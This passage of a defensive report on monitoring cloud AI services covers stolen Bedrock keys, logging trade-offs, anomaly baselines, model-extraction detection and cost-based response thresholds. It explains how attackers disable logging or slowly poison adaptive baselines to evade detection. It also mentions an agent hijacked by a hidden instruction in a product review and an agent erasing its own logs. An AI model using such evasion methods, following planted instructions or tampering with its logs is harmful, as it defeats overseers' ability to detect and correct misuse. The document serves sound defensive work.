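Storing the text costs much less than processing it with the model. One gigabyte is about 250 million tokens, which cost the invented company $1,250 to process. If its SIEM charges $4 per gigabyte, logging all the text adds about 0.3% to the cost of each call. A single agent that makes 10 calls a minute with 50,000 tokens each would produce about 2.9 GB a day, nearly half as much as the other 5,000 accounts together, but logging would still add only about 0.3% to its model bill.

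Privacy is a better reason to log less. The company's customers upload contracts, which contain personal data about people who have never heard of the company. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A full log also lets employees read documents that the application would not show them. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a travel agent program books a flight correctly, but its log stores the customer's card number and security code in plain text.

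Prompts can also contain working passwords and keys, particularly when developers paste in code. *AWS S3 Bucket Security* (McDaniel, 2026) describes cloud storage full of old logs and backups that nobody has searched for secrets. It cites a 2025 incident in which attackers used keys from a publicly readable storage area to gain administrator access in eight minutes. McDaniel works for a company that sells secret scanning, but it is clear that attackers who gain access to prompt logs could find credentials in them.

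Redaction software can remove card numbers and keys before storage because they follow recognisable patterns, but it is less reliable with a sentence that describes someone's illness. Keeping only a random sample of the logs reduces how much sensitive data is stored, but it also loses evidence. With a 1% sample, the company would keep about three out of 300 jailbreak attempts. If only one attempt worked, the company would have a 99% chance of losing the record of it.

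A short retention period for full prompts is a better compromise. The company could keep the minimum record for a year and the full text for seven days, encrypted, with a log of everyone who reads it. When an alert opens an incident, the software would preserve that account's text for longer. But if the company discovered an intrusion only on its 16th day, the text from the first nine days would be gone. Software that reads the stored prompts later would also be exposed to any hostile instructions in them.

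### Attackers who switch the logging off

Someone with a stolen cloud credential can check whether Bedrock invocation logging is on before using a model. CloudTrail records this check, which the company's own software does not need to make during normal work. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* (2026), a detection rule with instructions for analysts, recommends looking for the check when someone has changed the logging settings.

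The rule raises an alert when someone deletes or replaces the settings. Replacement can be harder to notice, because logging stays on while the records go somewhere the defenders don't look. Elastic warns that the new destination could belong to the attacker, but AWS accepts only destinations in the same account and region, so the attacker would first have to create or take over storage inside the victim's account. Administrators also change these settings for good reasons, so Elastic advises checking for an approved change request before treating the alert as an attack.

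No such alert will appear if logging was never turned on. AWS says intruders who use models in an account with no existing AI application seldom turn logging on. The company should therefore check the setting regularly in every region and deny model access in the regions it doesn't use.

Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, lists a developer who disables logging among the threats to agent systems, and asks whether investigators can trust an agent's logs afterwards. An agent that can edit its own log could erase the evidence after following a hostile instruction, so the tool server should record each tool call and send the record to storage that the agent can't change.

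According to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*, nobody can alter CloudTrail's 90-day event history, and changes to a customer's other logging settings don't affect it. A company with several AWS accounts can also create one log for all of them, which the individual accounts can't change or delete. A separate integrity check can show whether someone altered a log file after delivery, but it can't restore the original.

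Invocation logs take more work to protect, because Bedrock delivers them to the same account that the thief may control. The company can copy them to a separate account where the application's credentials don't allow deletion. If the copy runs every five minutes, the thief could still destroy up to five minutes of records.

Comparing two logs can reveal a gap even when no alert fires. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking the events a program sent against those that arrived for analysis. The invented company can likewise compare its own records with Bedrock's. If the application recorded 694 calls in a minute and Bedrock recorded 994, about 300 calls probably came from someone using the cloud credential directly. Those calls will be the ones without a matching trace number.

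## Detecting abnormal access with rules and baselines

Most misuse does not cause a mismatch between the company's records and Bedrock's, because a thief using a customer's key goes through the gateway and the application like any other user. In these cases the company has to rely on weaker evidence, such as the sender's address, the order of the calls or the account's past use.

### Matches with known attackers

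A match rule checks whether one value from a log entry is in a list of values that attackers have used. The value might be a network address or a user agent, the label a program uses to identify itself. If there is a match, the list entry shows why.

Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists three alerts of this kind in Defender, its cloud security product. A request from Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses, triggers a high-severity alert, as does a request from an address that Microsoft has linked to attacks elsewhere. A suspicious user agent triggers a medium-severity alert. None of the three alerts requires data on the account's past activity, so they work from its first day.

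Address lists miss attackers who use unlisted addresses. The machines that tested the decoy credentials within ten seconds were rented from Google Cloud, where many ordinary companies also run their software. Lists also go out of date, because a provider can give an attacker's old address to someone else. Microsoft notes that Tor has legitimate uses. A sender can also change a user agent at will.

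The company can make a better list of its own by planting a decoy key in an old code repository. No customer has a reason to use that key, so any request with it is almost certainly hostile. This catches only attackers who find the decoy. The company should look up addresses at the gateway, where each customer's address is still available.

### Sequences of calls

A sequence rule groups log entries by key or account and raises an alert when certain events happen in a set order within a set time. It works well for detecting the test calls that thieves make before using a stolen credential, since each call is harmless on its own.

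Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* (2026) is a prebuilt rule for Elastic's SIEM. It raises a high-severity alert when CloudTrail shows that someone used a long-term AWS key to successfully list Bedrock models, then successfully called a model with the same key within 15 minutes. Any of four Bedrock operations counts as a model call. Long-term keys, whose identifiers begin with AKIA, belong to individual user accounts, while production software usually runs under a role with short-lived credentials.

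Elastic runs the search every 10 minutes over the previous 30, which leaves little room for late logs. Suppose a thief lists the models at 12:00 and calls one at 12:15, but the second log entry doesn't arrive until 12:22. A search at 12:21 runs too early to find that entry. If the search goes by event time, the next run at 12:31 reaches back only to 12:01 and misses the listing. A sequence that takes the full 15 minutes can go undetected when a log entry is more than five minutes late, but the same delay wouldn't hide a script that finishes in seconds.

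Elastic's example of a false alarm is a developer trying Bedrock for the first time with a long-term key. An analyst should check whether the key's owner is a known engineer, whether the address is expected, and whether the call was the first of a burst. Elastic also advises moving all Bedrock work to roles, which would make any remaining alert more suspicious. It gives no measured rate of false alarms.

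On a busy key, the rule fires whenever a thief lists models, even if the thief never calls one. If the invented company's application used a long-term key, it would make 694 model calls a minute with it, so one of those calls would follow any listing within about a tenth of a second. Alerting on every listing is useful here because the application itself never lists models.

A thief can avoid the rule by waiting 16 minutes, or by calling a well-known model without first listing the available models. The rule also excludes stolen short-lived credentials, and it has nothing to match if the model calls go through bedrock-mantle with logging off.

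### Volume compared with the past

A volume baseline starts from a series of counts, such as one account's requests in each ten-minute window. The simplest test is the z-score, which measures how far a count is from the average in units of the standard deviation, a measure of how much the counts normally vary:

*z = (count − average) ÷ standard deviation*

A common rule raises an alert when the z-score exceeds 3. For an account that averages 40 requests per window with a standard deviation of 12, that means more than 76 requests. The thief's 3,000 requests on top of the customer's 40 give a z-score of 250.

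Chance alone also produces alerts. If the counts follow the normal distribution, a single count exceeds the limit 0.135% of the time. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, calculate a 12.6% chance that at least one of 100 such counts exceeds the limit. The company tests 5,000 accounts 144 times a day, so it could expect about 970 false alarms daily. Real use is more skewed than the normal distribution, as the costs of coding-agent sessions showed. Using the logarithm of each count reduces this skew.

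Past attacks in the data cause the opposite error, because they raise both the average and the standard deviation. Suppose ten windows contain 28, 34, 36, 38, 40, 42, 46, 52, 3,040 and 3,040 requests. The average is 640 and the standard deviation is 1,265, so the two windows with theft each have a z-score of only 1.9. Iglewicz and Hoaglin point out that in a sample of ten, no value can have a z-score above 2.85.

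They recommend replacing the average with the median, the middle value. The standard deviation gives way to the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that middle value:

*modified z = 0.6745 × (count − median) ÷ MAD*

The factor 0.6745 puts the result on the same scale as an ordinary z-score when the data are normally distributed, and the suggested limit is 3.5. In the example, the median is 41 and the MAD is 6, so the theft scores 337. The method tolerates bad data in nearly half the windows, but it fails on quiet accounts. If more than half the windows contain no requests, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero, so the company needs to set a minimum MAD, perhaps five requests.

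An exponentially weighted average needs no stored history and follows changes in use. JMP's *Statistical Details for the EWMA Control Chart Platform* (2026), part of the manual for a statistics program, gives the formula, in which λ is the weight of the newest value:

*new average = λ × latest count + (1 − λ) × old average*

With a weight of 0.1, a count of 60 raises the average from 40 to 42. Each count's influence halves in about 66 minutes.

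None of these formulas accounts for the time of day. The account that averages 40 requests per window might average 90 on weekday mornings and 5 at night. A thief who sends 60 requests per window at 3 a.m. stays below the overall limit of 76, but if the night-time standard deviation is 3, a separate night baseline would set the limit at 14. Giving each of the week's 168 hours its own baseline would leave too little data per baseline for most accounts. Thirty days would provide only about 26 windows for each hour of the week, from four or five dates, and one public holiday could distort them. A few broader periods, such as weekday nights, are safer.

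Palo Alto Networks sells a detector of this kind in Cortex, its security platform. The company's *Potential denial of wallet abusing AI services* describes an alert that uses audit logs from AWS, Azure or Google Cloud to detect a sudden spike in requests to a model. The alert has a 30-day training period, a 14-day activation period, a 10-minute test window and a 5-day deduplication period.

Palo Alto Networks' *Analytics detection time intervals* explains these terms. The training period is how far back the detector looks to build its baseline, which it updates constantly. Activation is the minimum log data it needs before it can raise an alert, so the detector gives a new installation no protection for two weeks. The detector compares the latest ten minutes with the baseline. After an alert, it suppresses further alerts for the same behaviour for five days, so a thief who triggers an alert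 on Monday, stops and returns on Wednesday might not trigger another.

The detector works per model, which makes it less effective for the invented company. All customers together send about 6,940 requests in ten minutes, and the thief adds 3,000, a 43% increase that a busy morning could also cause. Token use more than triples, but the alert's description mentions only requests. The alert's severity is low, or medium in one variant, so a playbook that acts only on high-severity alerts would not respond to it.

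### New values and similar accounts

A new-value check lists the address ranges, client programs and login methods each account has used in the past month, and reports any value not on the list. A peer-group check then measures how common the new value is among similar accounts. If customer 3,112 switches to a client program that most other law firms already use, it has probably upgraded. If no other customer uses the program, an analyst should look more closely.

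Microsoft's access-anomaly alert covers changes in user agents, address ranges and authentication methods. According to the documentation, valid requests may trigger it if they differ enough from earlier access. A new office or supplier could cause such a false alarm. A thief working from the customer's own infected computer would not trigger the alert, because the address and program stay the same.

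Defender has two alerts for cost attacks. One compares the volume of requests and responses with the resource's past use, and the other reports many identical requests to the same resource. Software can find identical requests with little computation by making a short fingerprint of each one and counting repeats. However, adding one random character to a request changes its fingerprint, so the method catches only attackers who don't vary their requests. It would also miss the faulty agent stuck on a failing tool call, because its conversation grows with each attempt, making each request different.

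Another alert fires when an application tries to use a tool in an unexpected way. Microsoft doesn't explain how it decides what to expect. One simple method is to count how often each tool call follows another and flag rare pairs. An agent that answers questions about documents should never go from a document search to a payment. But a shopping agent often reads reviews and then pays, so the call triggered by the hidden sentence in the product review might look normal.

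This alert has low severity and a visit from Tor has high severity, so a team that works through alerts in order of severity would investigate the Tor user before a hijacked agent that is spending money.

Travel and automation cause many of the false alarms in this kind of monitoring. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 6.7% for a system that scores behaviour in AWS accounts. Employees travelling abroad caused about 38% of the false alarms, automated software releases 31%, and administrators working after hours 21%. The researchers let staff announce their travel, scored the release software separately and allowed for declared maintenance periods. The rate fell to 4.1%, a reduction of about 39%, although the three causes had accounted for 90% of the false alarms. Each exception also gives attackers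 a possible way to avoid detection, since someone who has taken over an employee's account may be able to announce a trip.

### How an attacker can move the baseline

A baseline that learns from recent traffic also learns from an attacker's traffic. Suppose the thief knows how the detector works and wants to use the account that averages 40 requests per window. The standard deviation stays fixed at 12, so the limit is always 36 above the average, and the average updates with a weight of 0.1. The thief adds just enough requests to bring each window to the limit without exceeding it:

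*rise per window = 0.1 × 36 = 3.6*

*average after one day = 40 + 144 × 3.6 ≈ 558*

The limit is then about 594 requests per window, or 59 a minute, and the detector has not raised an alert. The fixed rule of 100 requests a minute would not have fired either. Over the day the thief sends about 42,000 requests, which cost the company roughly $1,700. Without the baseline, the thief would have run up $17,280, so the detector prevents most of the loss on the first day, but by the sixth day the thief can send at full speed.

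Updating the standard deviation makes this much worse, because every count at the limit widens the gap between the mean and the limit. With a weight of 0.1 for both the mean and the standard deviation, the standard deviation grows by about 31% per window, and the thief reaches full speed in under three hours.

A slower average is harder to move. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) gives the formula for a sliding window, in which each new value replaces an old one:

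*new average = old average + (new count − replaced count) ÷ number of counts kept*

Thirty days of history contain 4,320 counts, so one count at the limit moves the average by less than a hundredth of a request. But the average also adapts slowly to genuine growth. The table compares three settings for a customer whose real use doubles to a steady 80 requests per window.

| How the average updates | Average after a day of poisoning | Time until the doubled use stops raising alerts |
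|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.1 | 558 | 10 minutes |
| Weight of 0.01 | 92 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| Sliding window of 30 days | 41 | 3 days |

A long window and a person who can approve a customer's growth seem the best choice for the invented company, since a doubling is rare and one phone call can settle it. A fixed alert threshold of 100 requests in ten minutes also helps. No legitimate account has ever exceeded that level, and the alert would catch the patient thief after about 70 minutes.

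*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses this kind of attack mathematically for a detector that keeps a fixed number of observations, including cases where outside constraints restrict the attacker. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) tests poisoning on a detector of unusual network traffic and presents a defence. In earlier experiments by the same group, an attacker who increased the traffic by about 5% a week for three weeks had a 50% chance of escaping detection.

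### Slow attacks and attacks through many accounts

An attacker may not need to move the baseline to avoid detection. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) notes that suspicious activity can continue for a long time without matching a fixed rule or changing the statistics enough to stand out. If a thief adds 12 requests to each window of the example account, the z-score stays around 1, and the theft costs the company $69 a day.

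A cumulative sum can find this, because it adds up small excesses over time. With a fixed reference of 40 and an allowance of half a standard deviation, the calculation is:

*new total = old total + (count − 46), but never less than zero*

In normal use the total keeps falling back towards zero. With the thief's extra requests, the count averages 52, so the total rises by about 6 per window and reaches an alarm level of 60 after 100 minutes. A customer whose business has grown slightly would also set off the alarm. The reference must not update automatically, or the thief could shift it.

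Summing requests across accounts works on the same principle. Suppose 100 accounts each send 12 more requests per window than expected, and each account's standard deviation is about 12. Each account then has a z-score of about 1. Together they send 1,200 extra requests. If the accounts normally vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is about 12 × √100 = 120, so the group's z-score is about 10.

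Customers' use isn't independent, because most of them work during the same hours. Even a correlation of 0.1 between accounts would cut the group's z-score to about 3. If the company tested all 5,000 accounts together, the same excess would have a z-score of just 1.4, even if the accounts were completely independent. The company therefore has to find the 100 accounts first, from the traits they share.

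### New customers and product launches

A new customer has no history to compare against. Cortex's detector needs 14 days of data, and Microsoft says its alert for unusual sensitive data does not fire on new resources for a certain period. An attacker who opens new accounts can cause harm during that time.

The company can start from the average of similar customers and give the account's own data more weight as it accumulates:

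*starting baseline = (n × own average + 20 × peer average) ÷ (n + 20)*

Here *n* is the number of windows observed so far, and 20 is a chosen constant that sets how quickly the account's own data outweigh its peers' data. A new account that averages 100 requests in its first five windows, among peers that average 40, gets a baseline of 52. Its traffic would still raise an alert, which is reasonable for an unknown customer. The peers should be established accounts, because otherwise an attacker who opened hundreds of new accounts at once would help define what is normal.

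A product launch causes the reverse problem, because accounts have plenty of history but it no longer applies. If a new feature triples everyone's use overnight, an account that averaged 40 now sends 120, a z-score of 6.7, and all 5,000 accounts raise alerts. Cortex limits such floods by automatically disabling alerts from any detector that reaches 5,000 matches in 24 hours, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Analytics alerts and Analytics BIOCs* (2024). A per-account detector would reach that limit within the first window after the launch, and its alerts would then be off while thieves could hide in the extra traffic.

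Dividing each account's increase by the median account's increase solves most of this. If everyone's use has tripled, an account whose use has tripled scores 1, and one whose use has grown thirtyfold scores 10. The correction doesn't help when only a tenth of customers adopt the feature, because the median barely moves. The company would then have to compare adopters with other adopters, which requires a log field that records use of the feature.

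### Sommer and Paxson's argument

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why anomaly detection was common in research on network attacks but rare in practice. They argued that finding intrusions differs from the tasks at which machine learning had succeeded, not that the algorithms were poor.

Machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its examples. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector usually has examples only of normal traffic and must treat everything else as suspicious, which works only if the examples cover all normal behaviour. This is the closed-world assumption that gives Sommer and Paxson's paper its title. It fails for the invented company's first customer with a coding agent, because that customer's use was new but legitimate.

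Errors also do more harm than in other applications. A wrong book recommendation does an online shop little harm, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. A detector's score shows that something is unusual, but the analyst needs to know whether it is harmful. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. Network traffic also varies so much that it is hard to find a stable definition of normal, especially over short periods.

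Sommer and Paxson were also concerned about how detectors are evaluated. Companies seldom share real traffic because it contains private data, so researchers relied on a few old or artificial data sets. Past results become even less reliable when attackers adapt to the detector. Sommer and Paxson recommended choosing one narrow kind of attack, understanding why the detector should be able to find it, and examining the detector's errors by hand.

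Every request to an AI service can carry a customer's identity, which is one advantage over the networks of 2010. But the traffic is at least as variable, and agents are changing it from month to month. Two studies from June 2026 give an idea of how well the argument has held up.

### Measured results from 2026

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, follow the advice to choose a narrow target. They try to detect only the copying of a model through its API. Since single copying requests appear harmless, the detector tests batches of 1,500. It converts each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the batch with normal requests from the past:

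*difference = average similarity within the batch + average similarity within the normal requests − 2 × average similarity between the two*

If the batch resembles normal traffic, the terms nearly cancel out. The alarm threshold comes from comparing normal batches with one another, so the detector needs no examples of attacks.

Liu and colleagues tested it on 14 pairings of copying requests with normal ones, drawn from four published attack methods. It raised false alarms on 0.3% of normal batches and found every batch that consisted entirely of copying requests. When attackers sent only part of the traffic, detection depended on their share:

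| Copying requests in the batch | Batches detected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

With a million requests a day, the invented company would test about 667 batches and get two false alarms each day. If MiniMax had sent it 300 copying requests a minute, they would have made up 30% of the traffic, and the detector should have found them. A hundred accounts each sending five copying requests an hour would make up only about 1%, well below the lowest share tested. Testing each account separately would not help much, since an account at that rate needs 12.5 days to fill a batch. Smaller batches would fill faster, but on a data subset with 5% copying requests, detection fell from 74.4% with batches of 1,500 to 1.2% with batches of 100.

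Poisoning badly weakened this detector too. When attackers sent 5% of the supposedly normal reference requests, false alarms rose to 62.7%, and the detector found only 0.3% of batches with the same share of copying. The company would have to build its reference from requests by customers it has reason to trust.

Liu and colleagues also ran older detectors in their original form. PRADA, designed to protect image models, raised alarms on 51.6% of normal users and 49.0% of attackers, which is no better than guessing. Sommer and Paxson's warning about results that don't carry over also applies to the new detector, because its tests used public text datasets instead of live customer traffic and left out multi-turn conversations and requests that use tools.

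*Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* (Nandan, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) compares two detectors using 60 days of CloudTrail logs from five organisations. The researchers, most of whom work for the security company CrowdStrike, trained on the first 95% of the logs and tested on roughly the last three days. One detector was a set of expert rules that added points for rare services, errors and bursts of more than 50 events in five minutes. The other was a neural network that learned which accounts normally used which resources. A security expert graded every alert.

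| All five organisations | Expert rules | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 3,358 | 1,066 |
| Unusual but harmless | 3,282 | 942 |
| Low risk | 75 | 114 |
| Medium risk or higher | 1 | 10 |

The network raised about a third as many alerts, but more of them mattered. Even so, 88% of its alerts were for unusual but harmless activity, which is a measure of the semantic gap. One organisation produced three quarters of all alerts, so the totals mainly reflect its traffic. Seven of the ten more serious alerts came from another organisation, where the expert rules had found nothing suspicious.

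The network also missed the one medium-risk event that the rules had found, the manual deletion of a storage area from a browser. The same account had used that storage area several times before, so the network treated the deletion as a repeat. A fixed rule can catch this kind of deletion, which is a good reason to run rules and baselines together.

Nobody knows how many attacks both detectors missed, because the expert reviewed only the alerts. Nandan and colleagues recommend that users regularly check a random sample of the events that raised no alert. But if an analyst reviews 300 of these events and finds nothing wrong, the company can be about 95% confident only that fewer than 1% are malicious. In the largest organisation's three days of logs, 1% would still be more than 8,000 events.

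## Choosing a response and deciding whether a person must approve it

Responses to an alert range from adding it to an analyst's queue to cutting off all 5,000 accounts. The company first has to know which responses can affect the attacker, because a block in the wrong place hurts customers without stopping the attack.

### Where each response works

The gateway is the best place to block customer 3,112's stolen key, because a firewall block takes longer to reach every firewall and the thief can get around it by renting another IP address.

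The gateway and the firewall can't stop a thief who calls Bedrock directly with the company's cloud credential. The company has to revoke the credential, deny it access to models, or rely on the provider's quota.

How to revoke a stolen credential depends on its type. For a long-term Bedrock API key, AWS's *Handle compromised long-term and short-term Amazon Bedrock API keys* lists three options: deactivate the key and reactivate it later, reset it to get a new secret, or delete it. Deactivation is the best first step, because it stops the thief as well as deletion does and is easy to reverse. It may not be enough, so Elastic's *AWS Bedrock API Key Used for Destructive or Anti-Recovery Action* also advises checking for other access keys on the AWS user account that the key belongs to, since the thief may have created one as a second way in.

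For short-lived credentials, AWS provides a policy that denies every request from sessions that started before a chosen time. Stolen credentials from those sessions stop working, while the company's application can start a new session and continue after a short interruption. The policy doesn't stop a thief who can also start new sessions.

The company can keep customers online while it revokes a stolen long-term credential by creating a second one, switching the application to it, and only then deactivating the stolen one. If the switch takes five minutes, a thief spending $12 a minute costs the company another $60. At $2,083 a minute, the rate implied by the largest reported theft, those five minutes would cost about $10,400.

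Sometimes the cloud provider acts before the customer does. When AWS finds a customer's access key exposed publicly, for instance in a code repository, it automatically attaches a quarantine policy and notifies the owner. AWS says this protects the account without disabling the key and disrupting production workloads. But the policy, which AWS last edited in March 2026, blocks calls to Bedrock models as well as actions such as launching servers and creating users. A shoe seller's website might keep running under this policy, but the invented company sells answers from a model, so the quarantine would stop its whole service if its application used the exposed key. AWS also tells customers to follow the instructions in a support case rather than remove the policy themselves, which could prolong the outage.

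Some actions are better blocked before any theft occurs. An organisation-wide policy in AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Bedrock* blocks the creation and use of Bedrock API keys, which doesn't disrupt the company's software if it uses roles instead. Another example allows only approved models, so a thief could not switch to a more expensive one.

A provider quota limits the loss, but customers share the quota with the thief. TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers* reports researchers' warning that attackers who use up a quota can lock the owner out. Suppose the company's quota is 2 million tokens a minute. Customers use about 1.04 million and the thief tries to use 2.4 million, so the provider can serve only 58% of this demand. If the provider refuses the same share of each group's requests, the thief's spending drops from $12 to about $7 a minute, and 42% of customers' requests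 fail.

A hijacked agent needs a narrower response. In the example of the product review with a hidden instruction, the application can withdraw the payment tool and let the agent keep answering questions. This works only if the agent has no other way to pay. Dehghantanha lists overly broad access tokens among the conditions that enable attacks through connected services, and an agent with such a token might reach the payment service without the tool.

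| Response | What it stops | Whom it hurts if wrong | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert only | Nothing until an analyst acts | No customer, but it takes an analyst's time | Nothing to undo |
| Lower one key's limit | Most heavy use of that key | A customer whose use has really grown | Raise the limit at the gateway |
| Challenge | Simple bots on a web page | Customers whose software cannot answer it | Remove the firewall rule and wait for the change to spread |
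| Block an address | Requests from that address | Everyone who shares the address | Remove the firewall rule and wait for the change to spread |
| Suspend a key | All use of that key | One customer and all its users | Reactivate the key |
| Deny the cloud role | Direct calls to the model provider | All 5,000 accounts | Remove the policy |
| Withdraw an agent's tool | One kind of action | Users who need that action | Restore the tool |

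A challenge requires a browser to run a small script or a person to solve a puzzle. Software that calls an API usually can't do either, so a challenge has the same effect as a block for most of this company's traffic.

### Why most alerts are false

A detector can be right about nearly every account and still produce mostly false alerts. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, introduces the problem with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease, because there are so many healthy people that those who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick.

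The invented company checks 5,000 accounts in 144 windows a day, which makes 720,000 checks. Suppose thieves start using stolen keys on 12 accounts that day, and count only the first window of each theft. If the detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate windows, then:

*true alerts = 12 × 0.9 ≈ 11*

*false alerts = 720,000 × 0.001 = 720*

*precision = 11 ÷ (11 + 720) ≈ 1.5%*

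Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks. Twelve thefts in one day would be very bad for a company of this size, and with only one, precision would fall to about 0.1%. At five minutes per alert, analysts would need about 61 hours to read one day's alerts.

Finding more of the attacks hardly helps. Even a detector that caught all 12 would have a precision of only 1.6%. Reducing false alarms helps much more:

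| Legitimate windows flagged | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 720 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 72 | 13% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7 | 60% |

Axelsson's own example has similar results. He assumed a small computer network that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. At most 66% of alarms are real if the false alarm rate is 1 in 100,000, and about 2% if it is 1 in 1,000.

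He also asked how many false alarms a person would tolerate. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false. By that standard, an alert that is right 1.5% of the time is useless on its own, whether an analyst reads it or it triggers automatic blocking.

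### When acting costs less than waiting

How certain the company needs to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is a real attack, *C* the cost of acting against a legitimate customer, and *L* the loss that the action avoids if the attack is real. On average, acting saves *p × L* and costs *(1 − p) × C*. The company should therefore act when:

*p × L > (1 − p) × C*

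*which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + L)*

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version with a separate cost for each of the four possible outcomes. Elkan points out that refusing a large card payment can be rational even when the payment is probably legitimate.

Suppose an analyst will look at the alert in 30 minutes and then make the right decision. The thief would spend $360 in that time. The company estimates that suspending a legitimate customer's key costs $2,000 on average in refunds, support work and lost business. Suspending the key immediately is then better than waiting only if the probability of an attack exceeds 2,000 ÷ 2,360, or about 85%.

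Limiting the account to 10 requests a minute does much less harm, because legitimate accounts rarely send more than that. The company puts the cost of wrongly applying this limit at $50. A thief can still send 10 requests a minute, which cost $12 over the half hour, so the limit avoids a loss of $348. The limit is therefore worth applying if the probability that a thief is using the account is above 50 ÷ (50 + 348), or about 13%.

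Both figures come from comparing an action with waiting. If the company can also lower the limit, suspending the key saves only $12 more than lowering the limit and puts another $1,950 at risk, so suspension is the better choice only when the probability is above 1,950 ÷ 1,962, or 99.4%. On these figures, the company should raise an alert below 13%, lower the limit between 13% and 99.4%, and suspend the key above 99.4%.

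A single volume alert, at 1.5%, does not justify even the lower limit. Restricting every account that triggered one would do $36,000 a day of harm to legitimate customers and prevent about $3,800 of theft.

Elkan warns that costs are easy to get wrong when they aren't measured from the same baseline, which here is what would happen without the automatic action. In that case, the analyst would stop the thief after half an hour, so the company shouldn't count the $17,280 that the thief could spend in a full day as *L*. Doing so would wrongly lower the threshold for suspension to about 10%. Money spent before the response doesn't count either, since no action can recover it.

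The analyst's delay therefore has a large effect on the thresholds:

| Wait for an analyst | Loss while waiting | Suspend the key above | Lower the limit above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $60 | 97% | 46% |
| 30 minutes | $360 | 85% | 13% |
| 8 hours | $5,760 | 26% | 0.9% |

A company with no night shift thus has more reason to automate at night. But the table keeps the harm from a wrong action fixed, even though a customer whose key is wrongly suspended at midnight may stay cut off until morning. If that harm grew in proportion to the wait, the thresholds would not change.

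### Combining signals

The company can become more certain by combining different kinds of evidence. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack:

*new odds = old odds × (share of attacks with the signal ÷ share of legitimate windows with the signal)*

Twelve windows in 720,000 are the start of a theft, so before any alert, the odds that a given window is one are about 1 to 60,000. The table adds one signal at a time, using invented rates.

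| Evidence | Multiplier | Odds | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume alert | 90% ÷ 0.1% = 900 | 0.015 | 1.5% |
| New address range as well | 80% ÷ 4% = 20 | 0.3 | 23% |
| New client program as well | 60% ÷ 2% = 30 | 9 | 90% |

The first two signals together justify a lower limit. With all three, suspending the key would be better than waiting, but lowering the limit would still cost less on average. The absence of a signal also lowers the probability. If the requests come from the customer's usual address range, the probability after a volume alert falls from 1.5% to 0.3%.

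The stricter test also misses more thefts. If the company required all three signals, it would see about six alerts a day, down from 731 volume alerts, but it would catch only about five of the 12 thefts.

The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent both among attacks and among legitimate customers, and they often aren't. For example, a customer that hires a new software supplier changes its address and client program on the same day. If 30% of legitimate accounts with a new address also have a new program, the last multiplier falls from 30 to 2, and the probability falls from 90% to 38%.

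Elkan describes the same weakness in naive Bayesian classifiers, which multiply signals in this way. Their probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1, but they tend to rank cases in the right order. He recommends setting the threshold from past results. The company could look up earlier alerts with a score near 90% and count how many were attacks.

Signals can also come from different systems. In AWS's worked scenario, a single attack that began with a flaw in a web application set off permission, sign-in and Bedrock alerts. The company could combine such signals only if its logs tied them to the same identity.

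Some signals are enough to act on alone. For example, blocking the decoy key can't hurt any customer, so *C* is zero and the company should block the key at the first request.

### Limits of the cost rule

The figures so far include only the model bill. Suppose customer 3,112's key also gives access to its stored contracts, and the company values their exposure at $10,000. A thief can read them with a few requests, so lowering the limit would not protect them. Suspending the key would then be better than lowering the limit if the probability of theft were above 16%, compared with 99.4% when only the bill was counted. For many companies, the estimated value of the exposed data will affect this choice more than the detector's precision.

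Such estimates are hard to make. *Cost Models* (2000), part of a paper on the costs of intrusion detection, acknowledges that damage and response costs may not be measurable in the same unit. It suggests starting from cases where the right decision is clear and choosing relative values that produce it. For example, if a simple scan has a damage value of 2 and nobody should respond to it, the response needs a higher cost, such as 20. This keeps decisions consistent, but the values still come from someone's judgement. The costs also differ between customers, because a hospital may lose more from a half-hour suspension than a student would.

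The simple rule also assumes that a correct action harms nobody. That is roughly true of a limit on one key, but denying the cloud role cuts off every customer even when the theft is real. *Cost Models* counts the cost of the response separately, and recommends logging an attack without responding if the response would cost more than the damage. If a half-hour outage cost the invented company $20 per account, the total would be $100,000. Even at $2,083 a minute, a thief would spend only about $62,500 in that time. Considering only the bill, it is cheaper to switch the application to a new credential before denying the role.

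The rule treats each alert as one decision, although the company could wait for another window of data. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) models response as a series of decisions under uncertainty. The defender updates an estimate of the attack as new observations arrive and chooses when to act. In several of the models, the best strategy still has a threshold, but the threshold accounts for what the defender may learn by waiting. Hammar tested his strategies on an emulated copy of a computer network, whereas earlier systems with proofs of optimality had been evaluated only in theory or simulation.

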